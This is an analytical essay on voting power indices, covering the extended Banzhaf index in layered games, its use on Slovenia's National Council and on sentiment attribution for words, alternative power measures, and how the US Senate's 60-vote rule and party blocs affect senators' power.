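The extended index takes longer to compute than the product rule because it needs a product of up to K counts for each of a body's 2ᴷ combinations. Computing it for a single voter takes longer by a further factor of n, because the upward pass has to visit the whole tree. The downward pass for all voters then takes at most a constant multiple of the upward pass's time, so the table has the same entry for one voter as for all of them.

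The entry also overstates the steps needed. If every body has at least two members, a tree with n voters contains fewer than n bodies. If a program stores each extended index after first calculating it, the program needs only O(nK2ᴷ) steps, with no factor for the number of layers. In the 125-voter example there are 31 bodies, so the upward pass goes through 31 × 32 = 992 combinations. Checking every coalition for one voter would mean going through 2¹²⁴ coalitions, a 38-digit number.

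The first column is a simple baseline, not the best available method. *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (2012) credits Klinz and Woeginger (2005) with the fastest exponential algorithm then known. It also describes computing the Banzhaf index as *#P-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. The layered algorithm does not avoid this difficulty. In a single body with no layers, K equals n, so the method saves no work.

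For the same reason, the general algorithm would not work for Congress. The House has 435 members, and checking 2⁴³⁵ combinations is impossible. The calculation for Congress is easy only because all members of a chamber have equal votes, so counting coalitions by size is enough.

The same method works for unbalanced bodies. In the 25-voter example, 26 + 6x represents one body, with 26 ways to reject and 6 ways to approve. Expanding (26 + 6x)⁴ for the four other bodies gives 22,464 as the coefficient of x³, the number of ways exactly three of them can approve. If a body has w votes instead of one, x becomes xʷ. For bodies with small whole-number weights, the method avoids the factor 2ᴷ.

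Random sampling is another option, but very small indices require many samples. Estimating an index of 0.00536 to within about 10% would take nearly 20,000 random votes, and estimating the index of 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ equally well would take more than 30 billion.

### The Slovenian National Council

In the first of their two experiments, Randolph and colleagues compare Velenje and Ljubljana and find that a Velenje voter has about three times the power of a Ljubljana voter in the National Council, the second chamber of Slovenia's parliament. The experiment shows how fast the product rule is in a system they treat as balanced. The extended index would give the same answer in such a system, so the experiment does not test it.

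They are wrong to call the Council balanced, because neither group in a 20–20 tie can pass anything. They argue that a tie has a definite result, in which the members who voted against the proposal win, but every simple game has a definite result for every vote. Even splits make up 12.5% of all coalitions, and the passage probability is 0.437.

This doesn't affect their result, because the Council is the top rule. If the Council were one of several bodies that had to agree, the product rule would overstate the power of everyone in the other bodies by 14%.

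The Council is part of a larger system, but not one of that kind. Under the constitution, in Constitute Project's *Slovenia 1991 (rev. 2021)*, it can propose laws, give opinions, and require the National Assembly, the main chamber, to vote again on a law the Assembly has passed, but it cannot pass or reject a law. The first vote normally needs a majority of the deputies who vote, and the second needs a majority of all deputies. These thresholds are identical if every deputy votes. In a model without abstention, where deputies vote the same way both times, the Council would therefore never change whether an ordinary law passes. The figures for Velenje and Ljubljana measure power over the Council's own decisions, not over Slovenian legislation.

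The lower layers also differ from the model, in which one town council chooses each national councillor. According to the National Council of Slovenia's *Elections*, where a constituency covers several municipalities, each municipal council chooses electors, who then meet to choose the national councillor. Every municipality has one elector, plus one for each additional 5,000 inhabitants.

The record of the 2022 election, Državna volilna komisija's *Vabilo in gradivo 53. seja DVK 1.12.2022 mediji* (2022), lists 17 electors from ten municipalities for the Velenje seat and 66 from ten municipalities for the Ljubljana seat. The model uses councils of 33 and 45. If the electors voted independently between two candidates, a Velenje elector would have an index of 0.196 and a Ljubljana elector an index of 0.098, a ratio of 2, compared with 1.17 in the model.

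This does not mean that the final ratio should be larger than three. Multiplying through the extra layer would be wrong because the same councillors choose all of a municipality's electors, so those electors do not have separate electorates. The councillors do not have separate electorates either. The Municipality of Velenje fills its 33 seats according to party results, while the model has a majority vote for each councillor.

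Ties among the electors are a smaller problem. Three of the 22 local seats were tied in 2022, and officials drew lots to decide them. With two candidates, a fair draw gives each an equal chance, so the probability is still 1/2 when an electoral body has an even number of members. In Velenje and Ljubljana, only one candidate ran for the seat.

Randolph and colleagues suggest that Ljubljana's voters have less power because its council is small for its population, but their own formula implies that a larger council would reduce that power further. If Ljubljana had as many councillors per voter as Velenje, its council would have about 213 members instead of 45. Each councillor would be less likely to decide the choice of national councillor, and the gap between the two municipalities would widen from a factor of 3 to about 6.5. A simpler explanation is that each municipality has one vote in the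 National Council, although Ljubljana has more than six times as many voters. In the US Electoral College, by contrast, a large state has more votes than a small one.

### Words as voters

The second experiment does use the extended index. It concerns *vocabulary selection*, which means choosing a small set of important words for a language-processing model. A smaller vocabulary saves memory and makes the model easier to interpret. Patel and colleagues had already used the Banzhaf index in 2021 to measure how much each word matters.

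Randolph and colleagues treated the words of a customer review as voters and the review's sentiment as the outcome. A group of words wins if a software toolkit called Stanza classifies the text they form as positive, and loses if the classification is neutral or negative. A word is critical if adding it changes the result to positive. Stanza also divides each sentence into a grammatical tree of phrases and smaller phrases, which serve as the member bodies.

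The resulting game is unbalanced. In "The overcooked vegetables were not good", both "not good" and the remaining words are negative, so both groups lose, as both sides do in a Senate split 55 to 45.

The experiment used Yelp reviews, with ten sentences of each length. The researchers calculated the exact index for sentences of up to 15 words by checking every group of words. They ran the product rule and the extended index on sentences of up to 40 words.

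| Sentence length | Every group of words | Product rule | Extended index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 700 seconds | 4.3 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| 11 words | 1,301 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The extended index took about a third longer than the product rule, but it was 120 times as fast as the exact method for ten words and 220 times as fast for eleven. Adding a word nearly doubles the exact method's running time, and at that rate it would take about 2,600 years to process a 40-word sentence.

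A ten-word sentence has only 1,024 groups of words, so the exact method took about two thirds of a second per group. Arithmetic alone would take far less time, so most of the saving probably comes from running the sentiment classifier less often. A faster classifier would reduce all three running times.

### Why the sentiment results are approximate

The theorem is exact for any compound game, but a sentence is only roughly one. In a compound game, a phrase can affect the whole only through its own yes or no. The sentence "no one with half a brain would think this food is bad" is positive, yet Randolph and colleagues point out that both of its halves are negative on their own. A simple game cannot produce a yes when every vote is no, so no top rule could combine two negative halves into a positive sentence.

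Negation causes a different problem. In a simple game, an extra yes vote never makes a proposal fail, but adding "not" to "good" can turn a positive text negative. Randolph and colleagues report that such reversals were infrequent in their data, but they call this an anecdotal impression and give no count.

The classifier also makes mistakes. It might label "pretty" as positive even in "pretty good", where the word only modifies "good". The extended and exact indices use the same classifier, so such an error does not by itself make them differ. They differ when the classifier's labels for phrases do not combine into its label for the sentence. Even where the two indices agree, they measure a word's influence on the classifier, which may not match the word's influence on a human reader.

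The researchers measured accuracy by *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between each method's result and the exact index. They found that the extended index was closer to the exact index than the product rule was, and called its accuracy "relatively high". They plotted the errors by sentence length but gave no numerical values in the text, and they did not report how much the error varied among the ten sentences of each length. Sentences of 16 to 40 words, where a shortcut is most useful, have no exact index to compare with.

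The mean squared error can also be small when the relative error is large. In the 25-voter example, the product rule's squared error is (0.0625 − 0.00536)², or about 0.003, but its estimate is nearly twelve times the exact value. The mean squared error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical size of the exact indices.

For vocabulary selection, the ranking of the words matters more than their exact values. A useful test would compare the words that each method ranks highest and check how well a language model performs with the resulting vocabularies. Randolph and colleagues report neither. Their experiment supports the claim that the extended index is much faster than the exact method and approximates it better than the product rule does, but it doesn't show that the index selects a good vocabulary.

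## Which other measures have been proposed for supermajority rules?

The extended Banzhaf index corrects the arithmetic but still assumes that each senator is equally likely to vote yes or no, under which a 60-vote Senate passes only one bill in 35. Some other measures change the probability of a yes vote, while others give voters credit for outcomes that no single vote decided. Of the measures below, multiplying across layers is exact in general only for a variant of the Shapley–Shubik index that treats each body as a bloc. It fails for the Shapley–Shubik index itself and the Recursive Measure even when every body is balanced.

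### Voters who say yes as often as the quota requires

*How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the *adaptive Banzhaf index*, the probability that a voter is critical when each of the others independently says yes with probability equal to the quota. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, the other voters each say yes with probability two thirds. With a quota of one half, the index is the ordinary Banzhaf index.

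The proposal arose from a problem in Ontario County, New York. The county's board has 21 supervisors, who represent towns and city wards of unequal population and cast weighted votes. Under a 1967 ruling by New York's highest court, a supervisor's voting power must be roughly proportional to the population they represent. Weights proportional to population don't guarantee this, so counties search for weights that produce the right Banzhaf indices.

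One of the researchers calculated the best voting weights for Ontario County. For decisions that need three quarters of the total weight, the Town of Victor got 26.5% of the votes, although it has only 14.1% of the population and the next largest town has 12.6%. This gives Victor a veto, because all the other supervisors together have only 73.5%. De Raaij and colleagues call this veto "undeserving" because Victor's share of the population is far below the 25% needed for one.

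A high quota evens out Banzhaf indices, so a town that should have slightly more power than its neighbours needs much more weight. Under unanimity, every voter has the same index regardless of weight. Even a veto adds little to the index, because a voter with a veto is critical only when enough of the others vote yes, which rarely happens if each does so with probability one half.

De Raaij and colleagues also worked out what happens as the number of voters grows and each has a smaller share of the total weight. For coin-flip voting, their formula simplifies so that the power of a voter with weight w is proportional to

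(rʷ − 1) / (rʷ + 1)

Here r depends on the quota and the mix of weights, and is greater than 1 when the quota is above one half. The expression levels off as w grows. If the weights repeat in the pattern 1, 2, 1 and the quota is four fifths, a voter with two votes has only 1.66 times the power of a voter with one. Under the adaptive index the ratio is exactly 2, because power becomes proportional to weight in the limit. No other index in which all voters independently vote yes with the same probability has this property at every quota.

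The adaptive index also worked well on real data. The researchers calculated weights for all 16 New York counties that use weighted voting, with a quota of three quarters. Under the ordinary index, the largest town got an undeserved veto in seven counties. Under the adaptive index, its weight was slightly below its population share in every county. The weights came from a search that adjusts one town at a time, so they may not be the best possible, but exact calculations for small cases confirmed the pattern.

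For a Senate that needs 60 votes out of 100, each senator says yes with probability 0.6. A senator is critical when exactly 59 of the other 99 say yes:

C(99, 59) × 0.6⁵⁹ × 0.4⁴⁰ ≈ 0.081

The passage probability is about 0.54, and a senator's index is almost exactly its value under simple majority, 0.080. With coin-flip voting, the index is 0.013 and the passage probability is 0.028.

This is a drawback when measuring the filibuster's effect. The 60-vote rule makes bills harder to pass, but the adaptive index assumes that senators become more willing to pass them, which cancels the effect. A higher threshold gives senators no reason to like more bills. De Raaij and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a legislator's power matters when the vote is close, and that votes are usually close only if the probability of a yes is near the quota. That is a reasonable basis for choosing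 weights under a fixed quota, which was their purpose, but not for comparing quotas.

The index can also have different values for the same rule. In the game [3; 2, 1, 1], A wins with either B or C. Quotas of 60% and 70% of the total weight both describe this game. At 60%, A's index is 0.84 and B's is 0.24, but at 70% they are 0.91 and 0.21. For the Senate, "more than 59%" and "at least 60%" both mean 60 votes, yet the passage probability is 0.46 if senators vote yes 59% of the time and 0.54 if they vote yes 60% of the time. The researchers acknowledge this problem and note that it shrinks as the number of voters grows and that the law usually fixes the quota.

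They also prove that, under the adaptive index, for any supermajority quota, some set of populations gives an undeserved veto to a town with an arbitrarily small share of the population. Their examples depend on finely tuned numbers, and they conjecture that such cases almost never occur by chance.

In layered systems, the corrected two-layer formula works for any probability of voting yes, once the passage probabilities are recalculated. The product rule is not exact, but it can come close. In the earlier example of 25 voters in five bodies, with four approvals out of five needed at both layers, its result was 11.7 times too high under coin flips. If each voter instead says yes with probability 0.8, each body approves with probability 0.74, and the product is 0.168, less than 3% below the correct index of 0.173.

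Congress has no single quota, so applying the idea there requires another choice. If senators vote yes with probability 0.6 and everyone else with probability 1/2, the product rule understates a representative's index by only 8%. But this assumption also removes the filibuster's effect on the balance of power between the chambers. A senator then has 1.95 times the power of a representative, compared with 6.0 times when everyone votes yes with probability 1/2 and 2.1 times when the Senate decides by simple majority with a casting vote.

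### The Shapley–Shubik index across layers

Because Shapley–Shubik indices add up to one, each of 100 equal senators has an index of 1/100, whether the threshold is 51, 60 or 100 votes. In a layered system the threshold does affect the indices, but the product rule fails even when all the bodies are balanced.

In the town council with a mayor, a treasurer and a three-member committee, for example, the product rule gives the mayor 1/3 and each committee member 1/9, and both figures are wrong. The index averages a voter's chance of being critical over all values of t, the probability that each voter says yes. At a given t, the committee says yes with probability g = 3t² − 2t³. The mayor is critical when the treasurer and the committee disagree:

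t(1 − g) + g(1 − t) = t + g − 2tg

The averages of t and g are both 1/2, and the average of tg is 3/4 − 2/5 = 0.35. The mayor and the treasurer therefore each have an index of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A committee member is critical when the other two members disagree and the mayor and treasurer also disagree. Each disagreement has probability 2t(1 − t), so the member's index is the average of 4t²(1 − t)², which is 2/15, or about 0.133.

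The product rule averages each factor separately and then multiplies the averages, which gives 1/3 × 1/3 for a committee member. But both disagreements are most likely when t is near 1/2 and unlikely when t is near 0 or 1. Because they tend to occur together, the average of the product is greater than the product of the averages.

Supermajority rules add to the error. Suppose a proposal needs approval from two three-member bodies, one that decides by majority and one that requires unanimity. The product rule gives all six voters an index of 1/6. The correct figures are 1/15 for each member of the majority body and 4/15 for each member of the unanimity body. If approval by either body is enough, the two figures swap, but the product rule still gives everyone 1/6.

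The index can be calculated layer by layer using polynomials in t instead of single numbers. The corrected two-layer formula is exact for each fixed t, and averaging over t is the last step. Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio also give a general formula for the Shapley–Shubik index of a compound game. Unlike their Banzhaf formula, it gives the right answers for the town council.

They note that Shapley already knew his value did not fit layered games, and that in 1977 Owen introduced a variant that does. Owen's variant counts only the orders in which all the members of a body join one after another. For the town council, it gives the mayor 1/3 and each committee member 1/9, as the product rule does. The multiplication works because the variant treats the committee as a bloc from the start, so the variant measures something different from the original index.

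### Partial credit for an outcome

Under majority rule, nobody is critical in a 3–0 vote, so the vote adds nothing to anyone's Banzhaf index. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, argue that this is a mistake, because all three voters helped to cause the outcome. Their *Recursive Measure* scores each voter in every possible combination of votes:

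- A critical voter scores 1.
- A voter on the losing side scores 0.
- For any other voter, imagine that one supporter of the outcome switches sides without changing the outcome. The score is the voter's average score over all such switches.

In a 3–0 vote, any of the three voters could switch and leave a 2–1 result. A given voter is critical in two of the three possible 2–1 results and on the losing side in the third, so that voter's score is 2/3. The Recursive Measure is the voter's average score when everyone votes by coin flip.

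When k of n equal voters must agree, the measure has a simple form. If s voters say yes and the proposal passes, imagine supporters switching in random order until only k remain. A particular supporter is among the last k with probability k/s, which is also their score. The scores of all the voters add up to k, so the average is k/n. If the proposal fails, the same argument applies to the n − k + 1 votes needed to block it. With passage probability p, each voter's measure is

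(k/n) × p + ((n − k + 1)/n) × (1 − p)

The Recursive Measure is 0.60 × 0.028 + 0.41 × 0.972 ≈ 0.415 for the 60-vote Senate and 0.505 under a 51-vote rule in which ties fail. Raising the threshold from 51 to 60 therefore lowers it by less than a fifth, while the Banzhaf index falls by more than four fifths. About 96% of the 0.415 comes from bills that fail. A typical failed vote has about 50 noes, and only 41 are needed to block the bill, so each opponent scores about 0.8.

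In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) tested the Recursive Measure on five conditions about *blockers*, voters who can prevent one of the two outcomes on their own, such as a voter with a veto. The Recursive Measure satisfies all five conditions, while the Banzhaf index fails four and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two.

A unanimity rule with three voters shows how the Banzhaf index fails. Together the three could act as a dictator, whose index would be 1, and each also has a veto. Abizadeh and Vetta argue that each voter should therefore have at least 1/3, but the Banzhaf index is 1/4. The Recursive Measure is 5/12. Abizadeh and Vetta also require that a bloc containing a blocker have no more power than its members had separately. The Banzhaf index violates this requirement, because the three voters' indices add up to 3/4 while a bloc of all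 three has an index of 1.

The Shapley–Shubik index fails this second requirement in the game [3; 2, 1, 1]. A has a veto and an index of 2/3, and B has an index of 1/6. If A and B form a bloc, they control every decision, so their combined index rises from 5/6 to 1.

The choice of conditions favours the Recursive Measure, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The measure fails a condition that Felsenthal and Machover had proposed, which is that a blocker's share of the total power should be at least 1/s, where s is the size of any winning coalition. Abizadeh and Vetta reply that this condition concerns what a vote is worth to someone who wants to buy it, not how much power the voter has.

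They also reworded another of Felsenthal and Machover's conditions, which requires that adding a voter with a veto not change the ratio between the other voters' powers. In the game [3; 2, 1, 1], A's Recursive Measure is 2.35 times B's, but adding a fourth voter with a veto raises the ratio to 2.58. The new version compares only the credit for proposals that pass, and that ratio stays at 2. If the added voter can instead block the failure of proposals, it compares only the credit for proposals that fail. The change is reasonable because a new veto affects passing and blocking differently, but the Banzhaf index satisfies both versions.

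A more basic objection is that when an outcome has more support than it needs, only the group as a whole caused it. Abizadeh and Vetta answer that a group cannot cause something if none of its members contributes. Even if they are right about causes, someone who wants to know how often one senator could have changed the result still needs the Banzhaf index.

The Recursive Measure does not follow the product rule either. In the town council, each vote has a measure of 2/3 at both layers, so the product rule gives the mayor 0.667 and each committee member 0.444, but the correct values are 0.681 and 0.425. Using the committee's passage probability does not fix the error. A single person and a majority committee both vote yes half the time, yet replacing one with the other changes the mayor's measure, because the measure also depends on the number of spare votes in each body.

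### Joining a group that can change the result

*Groups Can Make a Difference* (Beisbart 2008) starts from an example by George Wilmers. Five people decide by majority but never split three to two, and the other 12 combinations of votes are equally likely. Changing one vote would never change the result, so nobody is ever critical, and a Banzhaf-type index based on these probabilities is zero for everyone. Yet the five voters jointly control every decision, so it seems absurd to call them all powerless.

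Beisbart's solution is to count how many other voters a voter would need in order to change the result. A voter has *rank* 1 in a given vote if they are critical, rank 2 if they would need one other voter of their choice, rank 3 if they would need two, and so on. The measure is the probability of each rank. In Wilmers's example, every voter has rank 2 with probability 2/3 and rank 3 with probability 1/3. If everyone votes by coin flip, the probability of rank 1 is the Banzhaf index.

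Beisbart gives a formula for simple majority, and the same reasoning applies to a 60-vote threshold. A senator has rank κ when the number of yes votes among the other 99 is either 60 − κ or 58 + κ. A group of ten or fewer, including the senator, could therefore change the result when between 50 and 68 of the others vote yes, which happens half the time. Under a 51-vote rule, a group of ten or fewer could do so 94% of the time, and a group of four or fewer could about half the time.

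The measures respond very differently to a rising threshold:

| One senator's value | 51 votes, ties fail | 60 votes | 67 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | 0.0796 | 0.0130 | 0.0003 |
| Adaptive Banzhaf index | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Recursive Measure | 0.505 | 0.415 | 0.340 |
| Beisbart: a group of ten or fewer is enough | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

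Beisbart's measures can give different values to rules that have the same Banzhaf index. With four voters, a rule that requires any three votes and a rule that requires the votes of either A and B or C and D both give every voter an index of 3/8. But a voter sometimes needs two partners under the three-vote rule and never needs more than one under the other. The measures still cannot distinguish a rule from its dual, so they give identical values to a 60-vote Senate and a 41-vote Senate.

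Voters with no influence also receive credit. Luxembourg's vote could never matter in the Council of 1958, but Luxembourg has rank 2 whenever any other member is critical, because the pair can change the outcome through that member's vote alone. This happens with probability 9/16. Beisbart considered counting only groups that need the voter, which would exclude Luxembourg, but decided against it because a voter's rank would then depend on how that voter had voted.

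Beisbart discusses three other objections. The first is that some groups would never vote together. He replies that people can have a power they never use. The second is that a group's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to form, since two opponents may find it harder to cooperate than ten allies. Beisbart accepts this but says that he is measuring opportunities, and that the Banzhaf index leaves out similar difficulties. The third is that the measures sometimes fail to rank two voters, because one is more often critical alone and the other more often needs only one partner. Beisbart sees no reason to expect that two people's power can always be compared.

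Multiplying the probabilities of ranks makes no sense, because reversing the outcome may require voters from several bodies. A layered calculation is still possible, but for each body it must record how likely each decision is and how many voters would have to switch to reverse it. It must also track whether the voter in question could belong to the smallest group whose switch would reverse the decision.

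### More than two options

In a *multichoice game*, voters choose among more than two levels of support, such as yes, abstain and no. The product rule fails here even if the voting rules treat yes and no alike, because one number per layer cannot describe all the ways a vote can matter.

For example, a chair and a three-member committee decide on a proposal. The committee votes yes if more of its members vote yes than no, votes no if more vote no than yes, and abstains if the two are equal. The proposal passes if there are more yeses than noes between the chair and the committee. The chair and each member vote yes, vote no or abstain with probability 1/3 each.

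Suppose a committee member changes from no to yes. The effect on the committee depends on the other two members:

| Change in the committee's decision | Probability | Chance that this changes the final result |
|---|---|---|
| From no to yes | 3/9 | 2/3 |
| From no to abstention | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| From abstention to yes | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| None | 2/9 | 0 |

The member's chance of changing the final result is the sum of the products in each row, 10/27 or about 0.37. Multiplying the chance of changing the committee's decision at all (7/9) by the chance that a change from no to yes matters (2/3) gives a single product of 14/27, or about 0.52.

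The chair's figure is also wrong because the committee's three decisions are not equally likely. The committee says yes in 10 of its 27 combinations, says no in 10 and abstains in 7. A chair who switches from no to yes changes the result unless the committee says no, so the probability of changing it is 17/27. If the committee were one voter with three equally likely decisions, the probability would be 18/27. Treating yes and no equally is therefore not enough to make the committee behave like a single random voter.

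### Another "extended Banzhaf index"

Monroy and Fernández (2013), in *Banzhaf index for multiple voting systems*, use the name "extended Banzhaf index" for an index unrelated to Randolph and colleagues'. They study votes with several possible results at once, such as an election in which each voter has two votes and more than one candidate can win. A coalition may have enough votes to elect one candidate but not another.

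Their index is a table with a row for each result and a column for each voter. Each entry is the number of times the voter is critical for that result, divided by the total for all voters, so every row sums to one. The index uses no layers or passage probabilities. Like other rescaled indices, it does not multiply correctly even when every body is balanced.

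## Do the corrected figures describe power in the actual Senate?

The corrected formula gives a senator 6.0 times the power of a representative. That ratio is correct if legislators vote by independent fair coin flips, but real senators vote mostly with their parties.

### The case for fair coin flips

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, defend using coin flips to study a voting rule apart from the people who currently vote under it. Garrett and Tsebelis had opposed applying power indices to the European Union, partly because the indices leave out governments' preferences. Felsenthal and Machover reply that an index treats the rule as "an empty shell" on purpose, because preferences and alliances change and a constitution should not be designed around those of the moment. To measure actual power, researchers can add information about preferences to the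 same model. Comparing the result with the coin-flip figure then shows how much the preferences matter.

They support this with a measure that Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed in 1999. Each voter has a preferred policy and votes for the proposal if it is closer to that policy than the status quo is. A voter's power depends on how much closer the results are, on average, to what they want than to what someone without influence wants. Felsenthal and Machover show that if all the preferences and policies are independent random points in a perfectly symmetrical space, this measure equals the Banzhaf index times a constant. So when the model contains no information about preferences, it reduces to coin-flip voting.

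The argument is weaker for the Senate than for the EU's Council of Ministers. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Britain and Spain might be far apart on fishing and close together on another issue. They acknowledge, though, that researchers often use a fairly stable left-to-right line for national legislatures, and the Senate's party divisions are also fairly stable. But the Senate's membership changes, as in the November 2026 elections, while the 60-vote rule stayed the same.

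### The case against

Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, argue that power indices look like pure mathematics but depend on a statistical model of voting. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip model against data from US and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of one vote deciding an election is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of voters, instead of 1/√n, because large electorates have fewer close elections than the model predicts. In an electorate four times as large, a vote is about a quarter as likely to be decisive, rather than half as likely as the model predicts. Because this result concerns elections, it is more damaging to the Electoral College calculation than to the one for Congress.

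*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports a more favourable result from an experiment in which participants controlled blocks of votes and bargained in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while vote shares did not. The experimenters had tried to remove every political force except vote trading, so the result provides little evidence about a legislature with strong parties.

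The coin-flip model also ignores how leaders choose bills. *One Obstacle among Many* (Curry and Lee 2022) tracks 284 priorities that majority-party leaders in Congress announced between 1985 and 2020. When one party controlled both chambers and the presidency, it passed no law on 43% of its priorities. The 60-vote threshold caused about a third of these failures, including cases in which leaders held a bill back because they expected to lose. The threshold therefore stopped about 14% of these priorities, whereas a Senate voting by coin flip would reject 97% of bills. The 14% figure may understate the threshold's effect, since leaders may not announce goals that have no chance of winning 60 votes.

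### Two disciplined parties

Congress Countdown's *All 100 U.S. Senators* (2026) lists 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents on 2 December. The independents sit with the Democrats, so the split is 53 to 47. Suppose each side always votes as a bloc and is equally likely to vote yes or no.

| Votes needed | Index of the bloc of 53 | Index of the bloc of 47 | Passage probability |
|---|---|---|---|
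| 51 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 67 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The larger bloc decides alone when passage takes 51 votes, but at 60 each bloc has a veto and is critical when the other votes yes. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* similarly describes the filibuster as usually giving both major parties a veto.

Raising the threshold from 51 to 60 lowers every independent senator's index. When senators vote as two blocs, the same change raises the smaller bloc's index by as much as it lowers the larger bloc's. Raising the threshold again to 67 lowers an independent senator's index much further but does not change either bloc's.

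The exact number of seats each party holds hardly matters when 60 votes are needed. A Republican senator's term ends on 15 December, when the Democrat Sherrod Brown can take the seat, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio’s US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington* (2026). That would make the split 52 to 48 in the Republicans' favour, and in January it becomes 56 to 44 in the Democrats' favour. Each bloc's index stays at 1/2 through both changes. If only 51 votes were needed, the January change would transfer all the power from the Republicans to the Democrats.

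Treating a party as one voter assumes that its members' votes can be moved together, not just that they always agree. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, give the example of two newspapers that are both certain to report a scandal. If one kept silent, the other would still report it. Likewise, 53 senators might always vote the same way even though none of them could change how the others vote. If every vote split 53 to 47, no senator would ever be critical at a threshold of 51 or 60, so each would have an individual index of 0. The bloc's index of 1/2 measures the power of a party that can move all its votes together.

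Real parties often can't do this. Curry and Lee attribute the other two thirds of failures under single-party control to disagreement within the majority. In 2017, for example, Senate Republicans needed only a simple majority to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act, but three voted no and the bill failed 49 to 51.

### What blocs do for their members

Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, studies blocs whose members first vote among themselves and then all support the majority's choice. With nine voters and simple majority rule, the chances of being critical are:

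| Blocs | Members of a bloc | Voters outside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| One of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| Three of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

Forming a bloc helps its members, but if everyone joins a bloc, they can all end up with less power than before. Gelman compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best individual choice leaves them all worse off. If only one bloc forms in a large body, its members have the most power when its size is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or about 14 members in a body of 100 senators.

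Blocs have a different effect under the 60-vote rule. Without them, each senator's index is 0.0130. If the 53 Republicans form a bloc that follows its internal majority, while the other 47 senators vote independently, the bloc needs only seven more votes, so it decides almost every bill. Each of its members has an index of 0.110, while each senator outside the bloc has less than one chance in ten million of being critical.

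If the other 47 also form a bloc, the Senate becomes a compound game with two balanced bodies, because 53 and 47 are both odd. The product rule is then exact:

Republican senator = 0.110 × 1/2 ≈ 0.055

Democratic or independent senator = 0.117 × 1/2 ≈ 0.059

With two blocs, every senator has more than four times the power they had without blocs, so there is no prisoner's dilemma. Senators who vote by independent coin flips rarely produce 60 yes votes, but two blocs that each vote by coin flip both vote yes a quarter of the time.

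All these gains depend on disagreement inside the bloc. Gelman also considers voters with different probabilities of voting yes and finds that like-minded voters gain no voting power by forming a large bloc. Their internal votes are rarely close, so a single member rarely decides the bloc's vote. The figures of 0.055 and 0.059 would therefore be too high for parties whose members usually agree before any internal vote.

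### A model with imperfect discipline

*Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2018) models cloture with parties whose members sometimes defect. Its example is the 2013 Senate, with 53 Democrats, 45 Republicans and two independents who vote together by coin flip. Each Democrat follows the party leader with probability 0.84 and each Republican with probability 0.94.

Zwillinger measures a party's influence by how uncertain the effect of its votes is. For each possible number of votes from everyone else, he calculates the chance that the party's votes will bring the total to 60 and the chance that they will not, and takes the smaller. He then averages these values over the others' possible votes and rescales the results to sum to one.

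When the Democratic leader wants cloture and the Republican leader opposes it, the scores are 0.35 for the Democrats, 0.35 for the Republicans and 0.30 for the two independents. When the leaders swap positions, the scores are 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. Zwillinger finds it surprising that two independents have almost as much power as a whole party.

Rescaling makes the first result look more important than it is. With these loyalty rates, cloture succeeds about once in 6,400 attempts, so each side's score before rescaling is only about 0.00015.

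The loyalty rates are also reversed. Zwillinger cites voting records in which Democrats supported their party 94% of the time and Republicans 84%. With those rates, cloture succeeds 32% of the time when the Democratic leader wants it. The scores become 0.29 for the Democrats, 0.48 for the Republicans and 0.22 for the independents. The Republicans score highest because the result now depends mainly on how many of them defect.

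A perfectly loyal party whose leader's position is known has no influence by this measure, because its votes are certain. But the same party has an index of 1/2 in the two-bloc calculation, which counts only its ability to change the result.

### Parties that connect the House, the Senate and the president

Party ties also break the independence between bodies that the layered calculation requires.

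In early December 2026, Republicans held the presidency, the House and 53 Senate seats. If the members of each party always voted together, the House and the president would approve every bill that the Republicans supported, and the Senate would approve every bill that both parties supported. A bill would therefore become law whenever both parties supported it, which has probability 1/4 if each party decides by flipping a coin. The Democrats would be critical whenever the Republicans supported the bill, so the Democrats' index would be 1/2.

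A layered calculation treats the three decisions as independent:

chance that a bill becomes law = 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16

Democrats' index = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

Both results are a quarter of the correct values. The extended Banzhaf index also gives 1/8, because it relies on the same independence assumption. Compound games can represent very complicated legislative procedures, as Felsenthal and Machover say, but they don't record that the same party votes in several bodies.

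The exact formula for voter i in body b still has two factors:

B(i) = (chance that i is critical in b) × (chance that b is critical in the top rule, given that i is critical in b)

The bodies' separate passage probabilities are enough to calculate the second factor only if the bodies are independent, in which case the condition in that factor makes no difference.

Weaker correlations between votes also cause errors. Suppose half of all bills are popular and half are unpopular. Each legislator and the president independently supports a popular bill with probability 0.6 and an unpopular one with probability 0.4. For popular bills, a senator is critical in the Senate with probability 0.081, the House almost always approves, and the president approves with probability 0.6. The product is 0.049. For unpopular bills, the product is practically zero, so the senator's overall index is about 0.024.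 Averaging each factor over both kinds of bill before multiplying gives 0.041 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.010, less than half the correct figure.

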